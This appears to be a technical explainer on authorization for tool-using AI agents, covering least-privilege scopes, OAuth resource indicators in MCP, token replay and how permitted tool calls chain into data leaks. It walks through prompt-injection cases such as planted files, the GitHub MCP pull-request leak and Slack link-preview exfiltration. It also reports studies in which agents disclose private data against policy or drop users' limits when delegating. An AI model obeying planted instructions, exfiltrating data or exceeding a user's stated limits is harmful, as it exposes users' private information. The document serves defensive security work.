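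MiniScope's hierarchy also ignores operands when it orders Google Calendar's scopes. It treats the general scope for reading events as smaller than the scope for reading events on calendars the user owns, because Google allows more methods under the ownership scope. It merges the scopes for public events and owned events because they allow identical methods, though a user would hardly regard access to a public holiday calendar and access to a private diary as the same permission.

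### What MiniScope achieved in tests

Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on the published methods and scopes of ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Notion and Zoom, with 32 to 247 methods each. A language model wrote the user requests, because real ones were not publicly available. They compared MiniScope with a second language model, which was given the plan and the table of scopes and asked to name the smallest sufficient set. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched MiniScope's answer for 70% to 83% of the requests, and two open models matched it for 20% to 34%. In requests that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's on average, and those of the open model Qwen 3 allowed 2.19 times as many.

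This comparison treats MiniScope's own answer as correct, so MiniScope can't score worse than the models. A model that chose a grant with more methods but fewer ways to change data would count as wrong. The models are also from 2025, and newer ones would probably come closer to MiniScope's answer. The comparison of time and cost depends less on which answer counts as right. For requests across several applications, the agent took 4.91 seconds without any checks, 5.23 seconds with MiniScope and 20.50 seconds when a language model chose the scopes. The extra model call also cost about 6 cents per request.

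Zhu and colleagues then ran the solver on the connectors through which ChatGPT and Claude reached other services in 2025. They compared the permissions that each connector requested with the smallest set for the tools it offered. Six connectors asked for too much:

| Connector | Methods allowed by the request | Methods allowed by MiniScope's answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Gmail | 50 | 32 |
| ChatGPT, Google Calendar | 12 | 5 |
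| ChatGPT, Notion | 32 | 13 |
| ChatGPT, Dropbox | 44 | 25 |
| Claude, Google's file storage | 45 | 27 |
| Claude, Notion | 32 | 29 |

ChatGPT's Gmail connector only offered ways to read messages, but it requested permission to modify and delete them. Claude's excess permission for Google's file storage came from an optional scope. The Gmail finding doesn't depend on the cost formula, because a connector that only reads doesn't need permission to delete. A program detected this mismatch without reading the connector's code.

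The burden on users is harder to judge, because Zhu and colleagues simulated the users too. Over three months of invented Gmail requests, 18% to 60% needed a confirmation, depending on the type of user. A language model told to act as a user who cares about security confirmed a quarter as often as under a system that asks about each method separately. A user who always chooses "Always allow" has to confirm only the first few requests, but the agent then keeps every permission it has needed.

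MiniScope finds a small grant for the agent's plan, but the plan may not match what the user asked for. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, a user asks for a reply to an email about an event. The email contains a hidden instruction to delete it after replying, and the agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then computes the smallest permission that allows both sending and deleting, which is full access to Gmail. The user is protected only if they notice that this is more than the agent needs to answer an email.

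If the attack needs no new scope, the user gets no prompt. Zhu and colleagues state that MiniScope offers no guarantee against a changed plan that stays within the permissions already granted, including the same call with different arguments. MiniScope would therefore not stop the agent from emailing the tax return in the invoice example.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, argues that least privilege has to cover the choice of tools and calls, the arguments of each call, the amount of data returned, and any authority the agent passes to other agents. It also finds no agreed way to score authorization systems for agents, and suggests counting wrongly refused calls, delays and the burden on users as well as the attacks stopped.

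Zhu and colleagues considered limiting permissions to specific arguments. For example, MiniScope could read the recipient of a Slack message from the plan and allow messages only to that person or channel. They left this as an optional extension because, like Sharma and colleagues, they expected users to tire of such detailed prompts.

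## What does a resource indicator add, and where does it stop?

A scope describes what a token allows, but usually not which servers will accept it. Suppose the file service and the mail service in the invoice example belong to one company and share an authorization server, login.example.com. The assistant could get a single token with both scopes, files:read and mail:send. Each call to files.example.com would then include a token that can also send mail. An attacker who controls the file server could copy the token from the request header and present it to mail.example.com. The mail server would accept it as a valid token with the right scope and send the attacker's message in the user's name.

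Security engineers call this *token replay*, and an attacker can do it without running a server. Microsoft's *Insufficient Authentication & Authorization* describes someone who obtains a token for a company's HR server through social engineering and presents it to the Finance server. The Finance server checks that the token is valid, but not that it was issued for Finance.

Replay works only between servers that trust the same authorization server. If the file and mail services each had its own authorization server, neither would accept the other's tokens. The risk is therefore greatest inside a single trust domain, which is also where South found that OAuth works best for agents. Agents add to the risk because an MCP client may send a token to a server the user has just found, while an ordinary app sends its tokens to servers its developer chose.

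### The resource parameter, step by step

*Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig, 2020), also known as RFC 8707, adds a request parameter called "resource", in which the client gives the address of the server where it will use the token. Some services had already invented their own parameters for this, and others had packed the location into the scope string. RFC 8707 lets the client state the location separately from the scope, which covers what the client may do.

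The client sends the parameter when it asks for the user's consent and again when it asks for a token. In the invoice example, the assistant first opens the user's browser with this request (with line breaks added and some security fields left out):

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
  &client_id=assistant-42
  &redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example.org%2Fcb
  &state=Rk83vQ
  &scope=files%3Aread%20mail%3Asend
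  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Ffiles.example.com
  &resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmail.example.com HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
```

Each value of the resource parameter has to be a complete address, and a client that wants access to several servers repeats the parameter. The authorization server can use the addresses to tell the user where the assistant will act. If a resource is missing, unknown or malformed, the authorization server returns the error "invalid_target". It can return the same error for a scope that doesn't fit the resource, such as mail:send at a server that only stores files. A client may also leave the parameter out, and the authorization server then decides whether to refuse, assume a default resource or continue without one.

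Once the user has consented, the assistant exchanges the one-time code for a token and lists only the file server:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=authorization_code
&client_id=assistant-42
&redirect_uri=https%3A%2F%2Fassistant.example.org%2Fcb
&code=8vTq2LmZ
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Ffiles.example.com
```

If the authorization server issues the kind of token that contains its own details, they look roughly like this:

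```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "user-7310",
  "scope": "files:read",
  "aud": "https://files.example.com",
  "exp": 1796432400
}
```

The "aud" field holds the *audience*, the server or servers for which the token is valid. The scope is only files:read, although the user also approved mail:send. Campbell and colleagues recommend that the authorization server limit the scope to what the receiving server can process and needs to know. This also protects the user's privacy, because a full list of scopes would reveal to the file service which other services the user has.

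The response includes a refresh token that still covers everything the user approved. When the assistant is ready to send the email, it uses the refresh token to get a second access token:

```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=refresh_token
&client_id=assistant-42
&refresh_token=Zw51hNcT
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmail.example.com
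```

This token has the scope mail:send and the audience mail.example.com. The check at the mail server now has two parts:

```
for_this_server = "https://mail.example.com" in token.audience
allowed = for_this_server and "mail:send" in token.scope.split(" ")
```

If the attacker at the file server replays the assistant's first token to the mail server, the token fails both the scope check and the audience check. A token with the scope mail:send issued for a third server would pass the scope check but fail the audience check.

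### One token for each server

RFC 8707 also lets a client ask for one token with several scopes and several resources. Campbell and colleagues treat this as a request for every scope at every resource, the "cartesian product" of the two lists:

*rights = scopes × resources*

For the invoice task, two scopes and two resources make four rights, and the task needs two of them:

| | files.example.com | mail.example.com |
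|---|---|---|
| files:read | needed | not needed |
| mail:send | not needed | needed |

The two extra rights may be harmless, because a mail server might not recognise files:read. Problems are more likely when services use the same generic scope names. Suppose a user wants an assistant to read files and add events to a calendar, and both services call their scopes "read" and "write". One token for both servers then also lets the assistant overwrite files. The authorization server can't remove this extra permission, because the token lists scopes and audiences separately and doesn't link each scope to an audience. With ten services and one scope for each, a single token covers 100 combinations of service and scope when only ten are needed.

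However, Campbell and colleagues encourage requesting a single resource mainly to prevent replay. Either server can use a token valid at both to act at the other, and the audience check passes because the token contains both addresses. The attack from the beginning of this section works again. Asking for a separate token for each server takes one more request and no additional consent.

They also advise including the path in the address when several customers share a host. Suppose a hosting company runs one MCP server for Ana's accounting firm at host.example.com/ana and another for a stranger at host.example.com/stranger. If the token's audience is just host.example.com, the stranger's server can take a token it receives and use it at Ana's. With the path in the audience, Ana's server would refuse the token. The address shouldn't be too narrow either. If an interface for managing accounts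 has separate addresses for users and groups, the client should ask for the parent address so that one token works for both.

Where possible, a resource indicator should be the server's real network address rather than an abstract name, so that the client can confirm that the server it is about to call is the one it requested the token for.

### What MCP requires

MCP had no authorization rules when it launched in November 2024. The March 2025 revision introduced OAuth 2.1, and the June 2025 revision required resource indicators (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*).

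The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol keeps that requirement, as does the working draft of the next revision. A client must send the parameter in both the authorization request and the token request, "regardless of whether authorization servers support it". The server must check that each token is meant for it, and must not accept or pass on any other token.

These rules are stricter than RFC 8707, where sending the parameter is optional. MCP requires the client to request an audience and the MCP server to check it, but it doesn't require the authorization server to write one into the token. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, the binding works only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability".

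An MCP server that follows the rules has to reject a token that doesn't name it as the audience, even when the token comes from one of its own users. *Token audience validation failed*, a help page from the API gateway vendor Zuplo, gives the example of Amazon Cognito, whose access tokens have no audience unless the client asked for a resource binding. A token with an audience can also fail because of a trailing slash, since the audience must exactly match the string the server expects. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists audience mismatches among the faults that developers report, including one that blocked requests in a project. Turning off the audience check would remove these errors, but it would also remove the protection the check provides.

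The rules also don't apply to servers without authorization, which MCP allows, or to local servers, which typically use a fixed API key that works for anyone who copies it.

### When the authorization server ignores the parameter

McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response*, describe an attack on a client that does everything right. It carries over to the invoice example if login.example.com knows nothing of RFC 8707 and issues tokens according to scopes alone:

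1. An attacker sets up receipts.example.net, an MCP server that offers to organise receipts, and the user connects the assistant to it.
2. The server's published description gives login.example.com as its authorization server and asks for files:read and mail:send.
3. The assistant requests those scopes and correctly gives receipts.example.net as the resource.
4. The user sees the familiar login page and approves. The authorization server ignores the resource and issues an ordinary token.
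5. The assistant sends the token to receipts.example.net, and the attacker uses it at mail.example.com.

If login.example.com works out the audience from the scopes, the token lists mail.example.com as its audience and passes the mail server's check. MCP also forbids clients from sending a server any token that the server's own authorization server didn't issue, but here the attacker chose which authorization server to list.

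The assistant can't detect the problem by looking inside the token. OAuth treats tokens as opaque to clients, and audience values have no common format. One service may use the address of its whole API, another a single path, and a third an internal name that doesn't look like an address. The assistant also can't rely on the attacker's description of its own server. The server could sign that description, but the assistant would need the right keys beforehand, which defeats the purpose of finding servers at run time.

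McGuinness and colleagues would therefore have the authorization server confirm the resource when it hands over the token:

```
{
  "access_token": "k7Qz_41.xW9",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "scope": "files:read",
  "resource": "https://files.example.com"
}
```

A client that found the server or the authorization server at run time, as MCP clients often do, must discard the token if the response has no "resource" value that matches its request. In the attack above, login.example.com would not return a matching value, so the assistant would not send the token to receipts.example.net.

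*Resource Indicator Response Parameter for OAuth 2.0* (Skokan, 2026) had proposed a milder version, in which the authorization server could omit the value if it granted exactly what the client asked for. If the value was missing, a client couldn't tell whether the server had granted its request or didn't recognize the parameter. The stricter rule avoids this, but it's hard to adopt gradually, because an MCP client that followed it today would have to discard the tokens of every authorization server that hadn't yet made the change. The proposal is also still an individual draft, and its October 2026 version was published without changes to keep it active.

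Confirmation doesn't stop replay when the token's audience covers several servers. For that, McGuinness and colleagues recommend *proof of possession*, which ties the token to a private key that stays with the client. The client must prove it holds the key each time it uses the token, so a server can't copy the token and use it elsewhere, as it could with a bearer token. This works only if both the client and the authorization server support it.

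### How many servers comply?

No one seems to have measured how many MCP servers check a token's audience. Researchers have mostly measured whether servers use OAuth at all, and many servers don't.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, searched two search engines that index internet-facing machines. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that answered properly:

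| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |

So fewer than a third of these servers could follow MCP's audience rules even in principle. Most of the servers with no login that the researchers looked at were tests or demonstrations, so this group is less alarming than it sounds. But one was a company's customer database, and anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

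*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an even higher share without OAuth, 380 of 414 audited servers. Some of the servers that used fixed tokens had predictable or empty ones, which protect a server about as little as having no login. The two samples probably differ in which servers they include, but in both, only a minority used OAuth.

The choice may not be up to individual developers. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) compares servers on Smithery, a hosting platform, with servers hosted elsewhere. None of the Smithery servers accept callers without a login, compared with 35% of the others. Smithery puts an OAuth gateway in front of every server it hosts, so developers don't have to add a login themselves. If hosting platforms also checked each token's audience by default, compliance could presumably rise just as quickly.

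Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 OAuth servers for nine kinds of flaw and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server. The nine kinds don't include a missing audience check, so the result shows careless use of OAuth but not how many servers would accept a token issued for another server. The 119 are also a narrow selection from the 2,428, limited to servers that let clients register automatically and that the researchers could test end to end. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, so MCP servers may not be much worse than the rest of the web.

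The evidence on resource indicators is thin. *EMA Readiness*, a small scan of popular connectors, found that none of those it could reach advertised support for RFC 8707, though a server can enforce the parameter without advertising it. The scan was about services that let employees use one company login at many MCP servers, where an unrestricted token would be easier to replay. WorkOS (2026) writes that developers still widely omit both the parameter and the audience check, but it gives no figures and has a commercial interest because it sells login software.

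Better numbers are hard to get partly because testing the check from outside requires a valid token for another server that uses the same authorization server. Cooperating companies can arrange this more easily than researchers can. The OpenID Foundation's *Gartner IAM Summit MCP Security Interop* (2026) describes a planned joint test of which MCP authorization features work at the scale of a large company.

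### When the MCP server is itself a client

Many MCP servers hold no data of their own and get it from another company's service. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 worked this way. Suppose mail.example.com is such a server and the user's mailbox is at a large mail provider. The assistant's token is valid at mail.example.com, but that server still needs some way to reach the mailbox.

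The easiest way for an MCP server to call the provider is to forward the assistant's token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this *token passthrough* and forbids it. A forwarded token works only if the provider doesn't check audiences or the token lists both servers, and either condition makes replay possible again. Passthrough may also cause the provider's logs to attribute calls to the wrong party, and it lets someone with a stolen token extract data through the MCP server. *Token Audience Validation and Security Compliance* (2025), the design record of an MCP server for the file-sharing software Nextcloud, calls the server's earlier use of passthrough "a critical security vulnerability". The fixed version includes the resource parameter and accepts only tokens with the MCP server's own audience.

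MCP requires the server to get a separate token from the provider's authorization server. Each token then has the correct audience, but the assistant's resource indicator doesn't affect the second token. The assistant may hold only mail:send for mail.example.com, while mail.example.com has full access to the mailbox at the provider. Whether the assistant can read or delete mail depends on the MCP server's code. An attacker who breaks into that server gets full access to the mailbox, regardless of the assistant's scope.

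A server in this position can also fall for a *confused deputy* attack, in which an attacker gets a program to use its legitimate authority on the attacker's behalf. The version that MCP's security guide describes depends on three habits. The MCP server uses one fixed identity with the provider for all its clients, it lets any new client register automatically, and the provider's authorization server remembers consent in a browser cookie. The attack then goes as follows:

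1. The user connects the assistant in the normal way. The mail provider asks for consent to mail.example.com and stores a cookie.
2. The attacker registers a new client with mail.example.com and gives a return address that the attacker controls.
3. The attacker sends the user a link that starts an authorization for this client.
4. The user clicks it. The provider finds the cookie, concludes that the user has already agreed to mail.example.com, and skips the consent screen.
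5. The provider sends its code to mail.example.com, which exchanges it for a token, creates a code of its own and sends that to the attacker's return address.
6. The attacker exchanges this code for an access token and acts as the user at mail.example.com.

Resource indicators do nothing against this attack, because the attacker wants to use the token from step 6 at the server it was issued for. MCP's remedy is for the server to show its own consent page for each new client before contacting the provider. The page gives the client's name, the scopes it requests and the address where the code will go. The registration in step 2 would have been easy at most of the servers Zhou and colleagues tested, since 114 of the 119 accepted any return address from an anonymous caller. The July 2026 revision discourages automatic registration but keeps it for older authorization servers.

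### What the audience doesn't cover

Suppose now that all the parties do their part. The assistant holds one token for files:read at files.example.com and another for mail:send at mail.example.com, each server checks its audience, and nobody forwards anything. Compared with the user's request, the two tokens fix the following:

| Part of the request | Fixed by |
|---|---|
| Read a file, send a message | Scope |
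| At these two services | Audience |
| The June invoice and no other file | Nothing |
| To Ana and nobody else | Nothing |
| Once, for this task | Nothing, apart from the tokens' expiry |

If a prompt injection makes the assistant email last year's tax return to a stranger, both audience checks pass, as the scope checks did.

The resource parameter could in theory identify a single file, because its grammar allows a path such as files.example.com/invoice-june.pdf. But this has the same problems as a separate scope for each document, and the assistant would already need a token to search for the file's name before it could request one for that file. Campbell and colleagues suggest normally using the base address of the whole API.

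How narrowly an audience restricts a token also depends on how the operator assigns tools to addresses. An MCP server may offer dozens of tools at one address, and a resource indicator covers all of them. If the company in the invoice example put its file and mail tools behind a single server, office.example.com, the assistant would need one token with both scopes and one audience, so the audience would no longer separate reading files from sending mail.

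Audience restriction protects the user from a server that obtains a token and tries to use it elsewhere. It doesn't protect the user when an agent sends their tax return to a stranger, because the stranger never handles a token whose audience could be checked.

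## How can permitted actions add up to a data leak?

The tax return can reach a stranger without a stolen token or a dishonest server. Suppose someone has shared a file called "invoice-june-corrected.pdf" with the user, and the file contains a prompt injection. The user makes the usual request, and the assistant makes six calls:

| Call | Server | Scope | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "june invoice" | files.example.com | files:read | pass |
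| Open invoice-june.pdf | files.example.com | files:read | pass |
| Open invoice-june-corrected.pdf | files.example.com | files:read | pass |
| Open tax-return-2025.pdf | files.example.com | files:read | pass |
| Send tax-return-2025.pdf to a stranger | mail.example.com | mail:send | pass |
| Send invoice-june.pdf to ana@example.com | mail.example.com | mail:send | pass |

Opening the tax return and mailing it to the stranger are the only steps the user didn't ask for. Ana still gets the right file, so the assistant can truthfully tell the user that it sent the invoice.

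The file server's log contains only a search and three reads. The mail server receives the tax return, so it could inspect the attachment. But people often email tax returns to outside addresses, usually their accountant's, and the mail server has no record of which address the user meant.

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for checking agents' actions as they happen, lists as a separate kind of attack a series of actions that each satisfy the policy but together cause a breach. Ordinary access control evaluates one action at a time. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, also includes attacks that chain individually harmless tools together. It includes only threats that someone had already carried out, in a laboratory or in real use.

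### Sources, sinks and paths

A *source* is an action that brings private data to the agent, such as opening a file. A *sink* is an action that can carry data to someone else, such as sending a message. One service can offer both, such as a mail service that lets the agent read and send messages. In a leak, data moves from a source to a sink through the model's context, which the servers cannot access.

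Suppose the assistant can read the user's files, mail, calendar and notes, and can write to the mail service, the calendar and a code repository. Any of the four sources can feed any of the three sinks:

*paths = sources × sinks = 4 × 3 = 12*

The user may have approved these permissions months apart, on consent screens that each described access to one service. None of the seven sentences on those screens, such as "View your files" and "Send email on your behalf", described a path like the one from the files to the calendar. Each new sink adds one sentence but four paths, one from each source. With ten sources and ten sinks, approving 20 sentences would allow 100 paths.

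This count leaves out messages that combine several sources, which can reveal more than any one source does. Shen and colleagues mention private facts that an agent derives from pieces of data that are each harmless on their own. For example, a clinic appointment in the calendar and a pharmacy receipt in the mail could together reveal an illness.

Listing the paths on the consent screen wouldn't solve the problem. The user would approve the path from files to mail because the invoice task needs it, and the agent could then send the tax return by the same path.

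### The lethal trifecta

A source and a sink don't produce a theft by themselves, because something has to make the agent connect them for the thief. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

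Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", starts from the weakness David C described, which lets anyone who can put text in front of the agent try to direct it. The other two capabilities give that person data to steal and a way to receive it. If any of the three is missing, this kind of theft fails.

Willison has collected dozens of reported cases, in products from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Amazon Q, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the channel through which data could leave. A vendor can do this when it controls the whole product, but MCP encourages users to combine tools from different makers, and then no single vendor can close every channel. Willison also distrusts products that claim to block 95% of attacks, because an attacker can rephrase the instructions and try again. He advises users to avoid the combination altogether.

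For the invoice task, that advice would mean not using the assistant at all, because the task needs two scopes that together can provide all three capabilities. The scope files:read provides the private data and, once a stranger has shared a file, the untrusted content. The scope mail:send provides the external channel. The advice better suits an assistant that only answers its user's questions about company files, which doesn't need an external channel.

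The trifecta also shows where theft is possible, but not how likely it is. Willison wrote in June 2025 that a model would very probably obey a planted instruction. Attacks succeeded far less often in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, so one malicious file may have only a small chance of causing a leak.

An attacker can get the three capabilities from different servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a large-scale study of MCP servers, divides such attacks into similar stages: taking in outside text, collecting private data and disclosing it. It found that 27.2% of the servers offered at least one exploitable tool. Development and testing servers ranked highest for collecting data, because they often read configuration files and logs that may contain credentials. Communication and email servers ranked highest for disclosing it.

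### Sinks that a scope doesn't reveal

To avoid the trifecta or count paths, a user or program has to know which permissions are sinks, but scopes make sinks hard to identify.

**Names that omit sending.** Gmail has several scopes that allow sending, and only one has "send" in its name. Google also sorts its scopes into three sensitivity levels:

| Scope | Google's description | Sends a new message | Sends a draft | Level |
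|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.send | "Send email on your behalf." | yes | no | sensitive |
| gmail.compose | "Manage drafts and send emails." | yes | yes | restricted |
| gmail.modify | "Read, compose, and send emails from your Gmail account." | yes | yes | restricted |
| gmail.readonly | "View your email messages and settings." | no | no | restricted |

Google accepts gmail.send, gmail.compose or gmail.modify for sending a new message. For sending an existing draft, it accepts gmail.compose and gmail.modify but not gmail.send, so an agent with gmail.compose can send mail in more ways than an agent with only gmail.send.

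The current descriptions mention sending, so a user who reads them can tell that the scopes allow it. Older or third-party documentation can be less clear. An older reference page for Google's Java library describes gmail.modify as "View and modify but not delete your email", and Knit's *Gmail Scopes*, a page for developers, describes gmail.compose only as "Create and open email drafts". Neither description mentions sending, so a developer or language model that relied on either page would unintentionally give an agent a sink.

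Google's sensitivity levels don't identify sinks either, because they are based on how much user data a scope exposes. Google puts gmail.readonly in the restricted level and gmail.send one level lower. The lowest level, "non-sensitive", includes a scope that lets an add-on manage drafts and send emails while the user interacts with the add-on.

**Writing where other people can read.** A scope for editing something is a sink if outsiders can see the result. Google describes calendar.events as "View and edit events on all your calendars", which doesn't mention sharing. But an app with this scope can add attendees by email address and write free text in the event's description, according to Google's *Events: insert* reference page. Google's *Create events* explains that the event then appears on the attendees' calendars. The app can turn off notification emails, though Google warns that some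 "might still be sent". So an assistant with files:read and calendar.events could copy the tax return into an event and invite a stranger, without any permission to send mail.

Shared documents can leak data in a similar way. Google's *Method: permissions.create* documents the call that gives another person access to a Google Drive file. The call requires either the `drive` or `drive.file` scope, and neither name indicates that it allows sharing. By default, the call also emails the new reader, and the app can add its own text to that email. An agent that can write to a public code repository can publish anything in its context to the internet.

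An agent can leak private data even when it is only reading. To fetch a web page, it writes the page's address, and whoever runs the site receives that address along with any private data the agent put in it. A web search also sends its query to the search company. Willison adds that loading an image or giving the user a link to click can have the same effect.

These sinks may not have a scope, because an agent can fetch a public page without logging in, and the user never sees a consent screen for the fetch. An assistant whose only scope is files:read could still leak the tax return through its built-in web browser.

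Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* (2025) includes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor of a data leak from Google Antigravity, a programming tool. Antigravity's agent could read the user's workspace and browse the web, and it leaked credentials and code by visiting a web page.

The request that leaks the data may also come from someone else's software. Okta, which sells login software, describes a flaw that Johann Rehberger found in 2025 in Anthropic's MCP server for the chat service Slack. The agent could read files and post messages. Slack automatically fetches the links in a message to show a preview, so posting a link with file contents in its address sent those contents to an outside server. The only Slack permission the agent used was its permission to post. Anthropic archived the server instead of patching it.

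*PrivacyFlow* (2026) tests agents in a simulated workspace with mail, a calendar, notes and social media. It never counts a call to a read-only tool as a leak, because it assumes that an outside attacker can't observe the user's environment. That seems reasonable in this setup, where reads go to the user's own mailbox and notes, but it would undercount leaks if the agent could also fetch web pages. *Silent Egress* (2026) monitors network traffic instead and shows that an agent's tool calls can carry data out without any sign of it in the agent's written output, so tests that check only the output miss these leaks.

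### The GitHub demonstration

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), published on 26 May 2025, showed a leak through a single MCP server. The server was GitHub's official one, and the researchers connected it to Claude Desktop with an account that owned a public repository and several private ones. The connection let the agent do three relevant things:

- read issues in the public repository, where anyone on GitHub can post one
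- read the private repositories
- create a pull request, which is a proposed change, in the public repository, where anyone can read it

A user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues in a public repository. One of them contained a prompt injection, and the agent then read private repositories and created a public pull request with what it found. The pull request included the names of private repositories, the user's plan to move to South America, and the user's salary. A token with GitHub's "repo" scope allows all of these actions.

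Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so an attentive user could have stopped the leak. Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop checking, but it gives no figures. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* more accurately reports this as the researchers' suspicion.

The attack didn't exploit a bug in the server. According to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*, the agent could reach the private repositories because the server works with the user's own account. Invariant Labs concludes that GitHub can't solve the problem through server changes alone, and that the system around the agent has to enforce the limits. This may be slightly too pessimistic, because GitHub's server receives both the reads and the write, so it could detect that a session had moved from a private repository to a public one.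 In the invoice example, the file server and the mail server each receive only half of the leak. But even GitHub's server couldn't reliably detect that the pull request's text came from the private repositories, because the model may have rephrased it.

The request concerned only the public repository, and a token limited to that repository would have prevented this leak because the agent could not have read any private data. Invariant Labs recommends this kind of restriction but finds that token permissions are often too rigid for agents. An agent copying a bug fix from a private repository to a public one needs access to both, which makes the same kind of leak possible again.

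GitHub (2025) announced in August that its hosted MCP server now scans the inputs of tool calls in public repositories for exposed secrets. The server blocks a call if it finds one, but most users can choose to proceed anyway. GitHub says this protects against prompt injections that trick agents into pasting credentials into public places. The scan would presumably not have blocked the pull request, because a salary and a plan to move don't look like a password or an access key.

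The demonstration doesn't show how often such attacks succeed, and it used Claude 4 Opus, which is now an old model. The researchers also staged it with their own repositories. Shen and colleagues describe what appears to be the same case as an incident in which attackers stole data, but Invariant Labs reports only the demonstration. The company was also promoting its own scanner and guardrail products. The demonstration still shows that permitted actions can add up to a leak, because the user's account allowed every call the agent made.

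### Disclosure in a single call

The agent can leak private data without reading anything new if the data is already in its context. The context may contain the user's profile, earlier messages or the results of previous calls, and the agent can copy any of it into the next call.

*The Claws in Plain Sight* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented customers. In each session, a model received a profile with a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and was asked to prepare a product offer through one tool. The privacy policy prohibited passing on any of these four values for this purpose. In most sessions, an outside memo presented the values as required. The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four versions of the policy, for 24 sessions per model and 120 across five models. A session counted as a leak if any of the four values appeared in the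 tool call's arguments.

| What the model was told | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| No privacy rule | 20 of 30 |
| A general rule to share as little as possible | 18 of 30 |
| A ban on sharing the four values | 14 of 30 |
| The ban, with a statement that it outranks memos and claims of authority | 8 of 30 |

Of the 120 sessions, 60 leaked, disclosing an average of 3.25 of the four values. The models broke the rule in 40 of the 90 sessions that had one. Under the strictest version, neither DeepSeek model leaked, but the three Claude models leaked in 8 of their 18 sessions. An instruction that reliably protects data with one model may therefore fail with another.

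The rates for individual models are less certain. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest overall leak rate, 5 of 24 sessions, but the researchers could extract arguments from only 14 of its responses and counted the other ten as not leaking. Among the 14, the rate is 36%. The researchers also tested each model on each combination only once and used the same task in every session. The tool had fields that suited the prohibited values, which probably made copying more likely. The researchers captured the calls on their own machine and didn't send them, so the experiment measured attempted disclosures.

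Reading the models' replies wouldn't have reliably revealed the leaks. The researchers searched the replies for wording about making an exception to the policy, but the two DeepSeek models, which leaked in 26 sessions, never used any.

A separate test showed no sign of a subtler leak, in which a model lets the income influence another choice without copying it. The two DeepSeek models made 60 calls with three different incomes and chose the same product tier every time. When the policy allowed them to base the tier on income, they did so in all 30 calls.

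### Leaks without an attacker

Data can also reach the wrong people when nobody is attacking. *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in areas such as finance, healthcare and customer support. The user's request set limits, such as preparing a batch of payments but not issuing them. The agents had about 11 tools per task on average, including tools for the forbidden steps. An agent asked to draft a referral letter, for example, could also call the tool that faxes it. Agents with OAuth scopes are often in the same position, because a scope approved for one task stays available during the next.

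The researchers measured *over-disclosure*, meaning that sensitive content reached someone the user hadn't allowed, through a tool call or a message between agents. They compared agents working alone, agents working as equals, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide up the work. The table gives the share of tasks with over-disclosure for some of these arrangements:

| Model | One agent | Four equal agents | Three levels of supervisors |
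|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.2% | 16.5% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.2% | 0.3% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.3% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% | 19.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol leading GPT-5.4 Nano | not tested | 0.3% | 32.2% |

A single agent with no attacker rarely disclosed too much, so the invoice assistant would probably handle its task well if nobody had planted the file. Over-disclosure occurred mostly in systems with supervisor agents. Xu and colleagues attribute this to how supervisors delegate, because an agent restating a task for another keeps the goal but often leaves out the user's limits. In the hierarchies, more than 70% of these losses happened the first time an agent handed on the task.

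The mixed team had the highest rate of over-disclosure. GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, rarely disclosed too much when it did all the work, even though it often left out the user's limits when it delegated tasks. When the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano carried out those tasks, nearly a third of them led to over-disclosure. Companies have a reason to build this kind of team, because weaker models are cheaper.

The exact rates are somewhat uncertain because a language model judged over-disclosure. In a comparison with human labels, it caught every real case, but 22% of the cases it flagged were false alarms. The measure also includes messages that never left the team of agents, so not every over-disclosure is a leak to an outsider. Still, that many false alarms wouldn't explain why the same model's rate rises from 0.2% when it works alone to 25.3% in a hierarchy.

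The user's limits were only in the request, so the tools still worked after an agent had dropped them.

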